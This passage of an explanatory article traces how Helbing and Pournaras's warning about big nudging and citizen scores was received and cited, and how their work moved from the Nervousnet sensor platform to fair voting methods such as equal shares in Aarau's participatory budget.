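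A bank or an employer could still combine an applicant's ratings into a weighted total, creating a citizen score without any government having designed one. Preventing this would take a rule against combining ratings or demanding to see them, and Helbing's project description contains no such rule. Communities can also be oppressive, especially if their members cannot easily leave.

The reputation system also conflicts technically with Nervousnet's changing identifiers. A reputation has to stay attached to someone over time, but the identifiers were meant to stop anyone from linking a person's data over time. Cryptographic methods can let people prove that they have a good rating without revealing who they are, but the plan does not mention these methods. Nobody had built the reputation system by January 2016, so the conflict had not yet arisen in practice. The objection shows that having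 several ratings is not enough to prevent a citizen score, though it doesn't show that Helbing wanted one under another name.

### Who chooses the filter?

Helbing wanted everyone to be able to run search algorithms of their own choice, to take power away from those who build information filters. Nervousnet only let users apply their own methods of analysis to the shared sensor data. It gave them no new control over search engines or news feeds, the original subjects of the warning about filters.

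Lawmakers and companies have since moved some way towards the idea. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. People can therefore refuse a personalised filter, but the alternative still comes from the same company. The social network Bluesky is closer to what Helbing had in mind, because its users can create their own feeds or choose among those built by other people.

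Letting people choose their own filters addresses the fear of remote control better than the fear of polarisation. It takes power away from the platform's owner, but people can still pick a feed that shows them only opinions they already hold.

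## How was the article received, cited and carried forward?

The first coverage focused more on Nervousnet than on the warning. Delta reported Helbing's plea that well-informed citizens, not companies or governments, should take the lead on Big Data. It then discussed open data, jobs and the app, which was supposed to become the Big Data equivalent of Wikipedia or Linux. The article didn't mention nudging or citizen scores. The EASE summary left out the warning altogether and described a "privacy-preserving" network that would empower citizens and create jobs.

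ETH Zurich's press release devoted more space to the warning but ended hopefully. In the copy distributed by the science news service idw, Helbing said that a citizen score would not fit the culture of Western democracies and that there were signs of being "on the right track".

### What later writers took from it

Later works have cited the comment for different reasons. *A "Social Bitcoin" could sustain a democratic digital world* (2016) lists it next to an article on decentralised data commons, which suggests an interest in the platform. In a 2016 essay, Helbing and a colleague cited it for the meaning of "digital democracy". In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues cited it when asking why digital solutions still fall so far short of their promises. These works are too few to establish which use is most common, and Helbing co-wrote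 most of them.

Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) repeated the warning in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*. They asked whether AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets the United Nations had set for 2030. They found published evidence that it could help with 134 targets and hinder 59, with some in both groups.

They wrote that AI might encourage nationalism and hatred of minorities, and bias elections, in places without democratic control. They cited only Helbing and Pournaras's comment for this. In the next sentence, they wrote that big nudging damages social cohesion, democratic principles and even human rights, citing an article by Helbing and eight others. They then wrote that AI has been used to develop citizen scores, citing a chapter that Helbing wrote with Jan Nagler and Jeroen van den Hoven, in a book that Helbing edited.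 Helbing was an author of all three sources, so they are not independent of one another.

The sentence about nationalism says only that AI "might" have these effects. An opinion piece is a fair source for a possibility someone has raised, but it can't show how likely that possibility is. The sentence about citizen scores is unqualified, and it is more doubtful because China's social credit system makes little use of AI.

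Vinuesa and colleagues had rules that should have caught this problem. They did not accept "educated conjectures" as evidence. They also weighted their sources, giving 1 to studies with strong, generalisable data and 0.25 to purely theoretical or speculative work. If speculation was the only evidence that AI would hinder a target, that target counted as a quarter. With these weights, the share of targets that AI might hinder fell from 35 to 23 per cent, while the share it might help fell only from 79 to 71. The researchers acknowledged that the evidence of harm was weaker overall. But the grades are in a supplementary file, so a reader of the article alone cannot tell that the sentence about nationalism rests on an opinion.

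The meaning of "big nudging" also shifted within an article by Vinuesa and colleagues. They first use the term for steering people's decisions by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, which is close to Helbing's meaning, and later for political and commercial propaganda that automated accounts spread on social media. Such propaganda need not be tailored to anyone, so evidence about its effects is of little use for judging the personalised steering that Helbing feared.

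### The Digital Manifesto

The article that Vinuesa and colleagues cited on big nudging is known as the Digital Manifesto. Helbing wrote it with eight co-authors, including the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. It first appeared in 2015 in the German magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft, under a title that means "Digital democracy instead of data dictatorship". The English version followed in February 2017, according to the book edition of Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017).

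The Scientific American version urges readers to follow ten principles:

1. Decentralise information systems.
2. Support informational self-determination and participation.
3. Make systems more transparent, so that people can trust them.
4. Reduce the distortion and pollution of information.
5. Let users control their information filters.
6. Support social and economic diversity.
7. Make it easier for systems to work together and for people to collaborate.
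8. Create digital assistants and coordination tools.
9. Support collective intelligence.
10. Promote responsible behaviour through digital literacy and enlightenment.

Most of these principles also appear in the comment and the plans for Nervousnet, especially those on decentralisation, self-determination and filters. But none of the ten depends on a particular platform. A government could teach digital literacy or require companies to open their filters even if nobody installed the Nervousnet app. This made the Manifesto easier to adopt, and Nervousnet's later decline did not count against it. The same generality left the principles vague. For example, they do not specify who should decide what counts as "pollution" of information, and a government could use that principle to justify censorship.

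The Manifesto was also better placed to start a public debate because it appeared in popular magazines in two languages. Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, has counted at least 106 citations of the book edition of the Scientific American article, excluding citations of the two magazine versions. Vinuesa and colleagues cited the Manifesto three times and the comment once. All this suggests the Manifesto had the wider reach, though scholarly citations are a poor measure of public debate.

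### What does "digital democracy" mean?

In 2016 Dhruva Jaishankar, a fellow at Brookings India, argued in the Huffington Post that digital democracy was making the world ungovernable. Helbing and Klauser (2016), in *How to make democracy work in the digital age*, replied that he had defined the term wrongly. They argued that digital democracy meant more than ordinary politics in a world of digital media, and cited "Build digital democracy" for the proper meaning.

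They conceded that social media create filter bubbles and spread misinformation, and that many people were voting in protest. Their remedy was a "Massive Open Online Deliberation Platform". People would put their arguments on a virtual table, and the platform would sort them by point of view. Participants would then look for solutions that combined several views, and might still take a majority vote at the end. Elected moderators would keep the discussion fair, AI would look for chatbots, and contributors with a good reputation could become more visible.

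Brexit was their main example. If politicians had known how voters ranked immigration against economic ties, they could have tried to separate the two issues and find a result that fewer people hated. This is a good objection to referendums that offer only yes or no. But the EU tied access to its single market to free movement of people, so the two issues were hard to separate, and British voters could have faced the same choice even after ranking their preferences perfectly.

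Helbing and Klauser also changed the subject in their reply. By their account, Jaishankar's complaint was about the effects of existing digital politics, but they defended a platform that nobody had yet built on the scale they wanted. They admitted that attracting enough people would be crucial and wrote that no obstacle was insurmountable, but they didn't show how to attract enough people.

In *Five Hacks for Digital Democracy*, also published in *Nature*, Beth Simone Noveck (2017) interpreted the election of Donald Trump, the Brexit vote and Colombia's initial rejection of a peace deal as signs of dissatisfaction with the status quo. She noted that citizens have little influence between elections and urged researchers to find out how technology can improve public institutions. Her proposal is compatible with Helbing and Pournaras's, but it puts more emphasis on government. This matters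 because a citizens' network can collect excellent data on air pollution and change nothing if the city council has no procedure for using them.

The media scholar Christian Fuchs raises a more basic difficulty in *What is and how do we achieve a resilient digital democracy?* (2026). He supports platforms owned by their users or run by public bodies, but warns that they can also serve authoritarian or fascist interests. He still thinks they are more likely than private companies to act in the public interest, because no single owner controls them. He also observes that most such platforms stay small, unknown and short of money, with Wikipedia among the few exceptions. Fuchs was writing about alternative platforms in general, but Nervousnet fits the description well, and Delta's comparison with Wikipedia now looks very optimistic.

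Fuchs, Museba and Friesch (2026), in *The Futures of Digital Democracy*, developed the warning in four fictional scenarios for 2050. They treated participation and democracy as separate dimensions, so one of the four is "participatory digital authoritarianism". Under such a system, a government could let residents vote online on every new park while jailing the opposition. The scenarios are not forecasts, but the distinction matters for Helbing and Pournaras's plan because their citizens' network could give people a say in many local decisions without protecting the courts, the press or the right to remove a government.

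### From sensors to ballots

Helbing and Pournaras still make much the same case against central control. In their 2026 introduction to a handbook on AI and democracy, Pournaras and colleagues repeat that data grow faster than anyone can process or transmit them, and that no science can determine what a government should maximise. Their remedy has changed more, with the handbook's 34 chapters largely about AI-assisted voting, deliberation and self-governance.

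This change was already visible in *Democracy by Design* (Helbing, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023), a research agenda with 14 authors, including Pournaras. Helbing and colleagues proposed studying three areas: citizens' involvement in collective decisions, openness and accountability in government, and fairer representation. They did not include measuring the environment with phones. They also warned that digital tools could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

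The best test of the new direction was in Aarau, a small Swiss city that let residents decide in 2023 how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs on local projects. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that residents proposed more than 161 ideas, of which 33 reached the ballot. Immigrants and teenagers were eligible, and 1,703 of the 14,310 eligible people took part, about 12 per cent. Each voter had ten points to divide among at least three projects.

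The city chose the winners by the method of equal shares. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) explains that this method gives every voter control of an equal part of the budget, and a project can win only if its supporters' shares cover its cost. Suppose 100 residents have 10,000 francs to spend. Sixty want a playground for 9,000, and 55 of those would also like a picnic area for 5,000. The other 40 want a book exchange and a concert, at 2,000 each. The standard method funds the most popular project first, so the playground wins and leaves too little for anything else. Under equal shares, each resident controls 100 francs, so the playground's 60 supporters have only 6,000 and cannot afford it. But 55 of them can pay for the picnic area, and the other 40 residents can pay for both of their projects. This gives 95 people something they wanted, compared with 60 under the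 standard method, although the 60 playground supporters lose their favourite.

Similarly, equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, whereas the standard method would have funded seven from the same ballots. It funded 12 cheaper projects instead of two expensive ones that were the third and sixth most popular. By Pournaras's figures, this raised the share of citizens whose preferences were satisfied from 50 to 75 per cent and gave five districts more projects.

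The figure of seven was calculated, not produced by a second election. Residents knew about equal shares when they proposed their ideas, and the average project took up a 48.4 per cent smaller share of the budget than is typical under the standard method. If they had expected the standard method, they would probably have proposed different projects. Funding more projects is also not always better. Pournaras accepts that large infrastructure projects lose out and suggests building them in stages, which could work for a network of cycle lanes but not for a footbridge.

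The researchers also surveyed residents before and after the vote to find out whether they would accept the new method. The first survey asked about their politics, their trust in the city and their digital skills. The second asked people to repeat their votes and identify the winners. The questions were published with *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The first survey had 3,593 participants and the second 808. After the vote, 26 per cent more people preferred the new method than before, and 44 per cent more considered it fairer.

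This is encouraging, but everyone in Aarau voted under the same rules, so there was no comparison group. Opinions might have improved because of the new method, the publicity campaign or because people enjoyed being asked. People who disliked the process may also have skipped the second survey. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), which reuses the Aarau data, reports that only 222 of the voters completed the demographic and political surveys. Pournaras found that altruism and willingness to compromise explained people's shift towards the new method, and suggested that adopting it would strengthen those values. That doesn't follow, because people who already like compromise may prefer a voting method that produces it.

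Equal shares has nevertheless spread, unlike Nervousnet. Wieliczka in Poland also used it in 2023, and Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland followed. People have to do much less for it than for a sensor network. Most residents only need to vote once, and the city provides the money, although people who propose a project often carry it out themselves.

Low turnout remains a problem, and Pournaras and his colleagues have studied whether AI could stand in for people who do not vote. They tested more than 50,000 simulated voters, based on the profiles of real ones, in 363 scenarios drawn from participatory budgets and national elections. The AI's mistakes changed the results less under methods such as equal shares than under the standard method. The language models they used, such as GPT-3.5, were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the error sizes they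 measured are out of date.

Pournaras concluded that nothing can replace real participation. AI representatives would also bring back the problem that he and Helbing raised in 2015. To predict how someone would vote, the software needs personal data about them, and whoever builds it could bias thousands of votes at once without the absent voters noticing.
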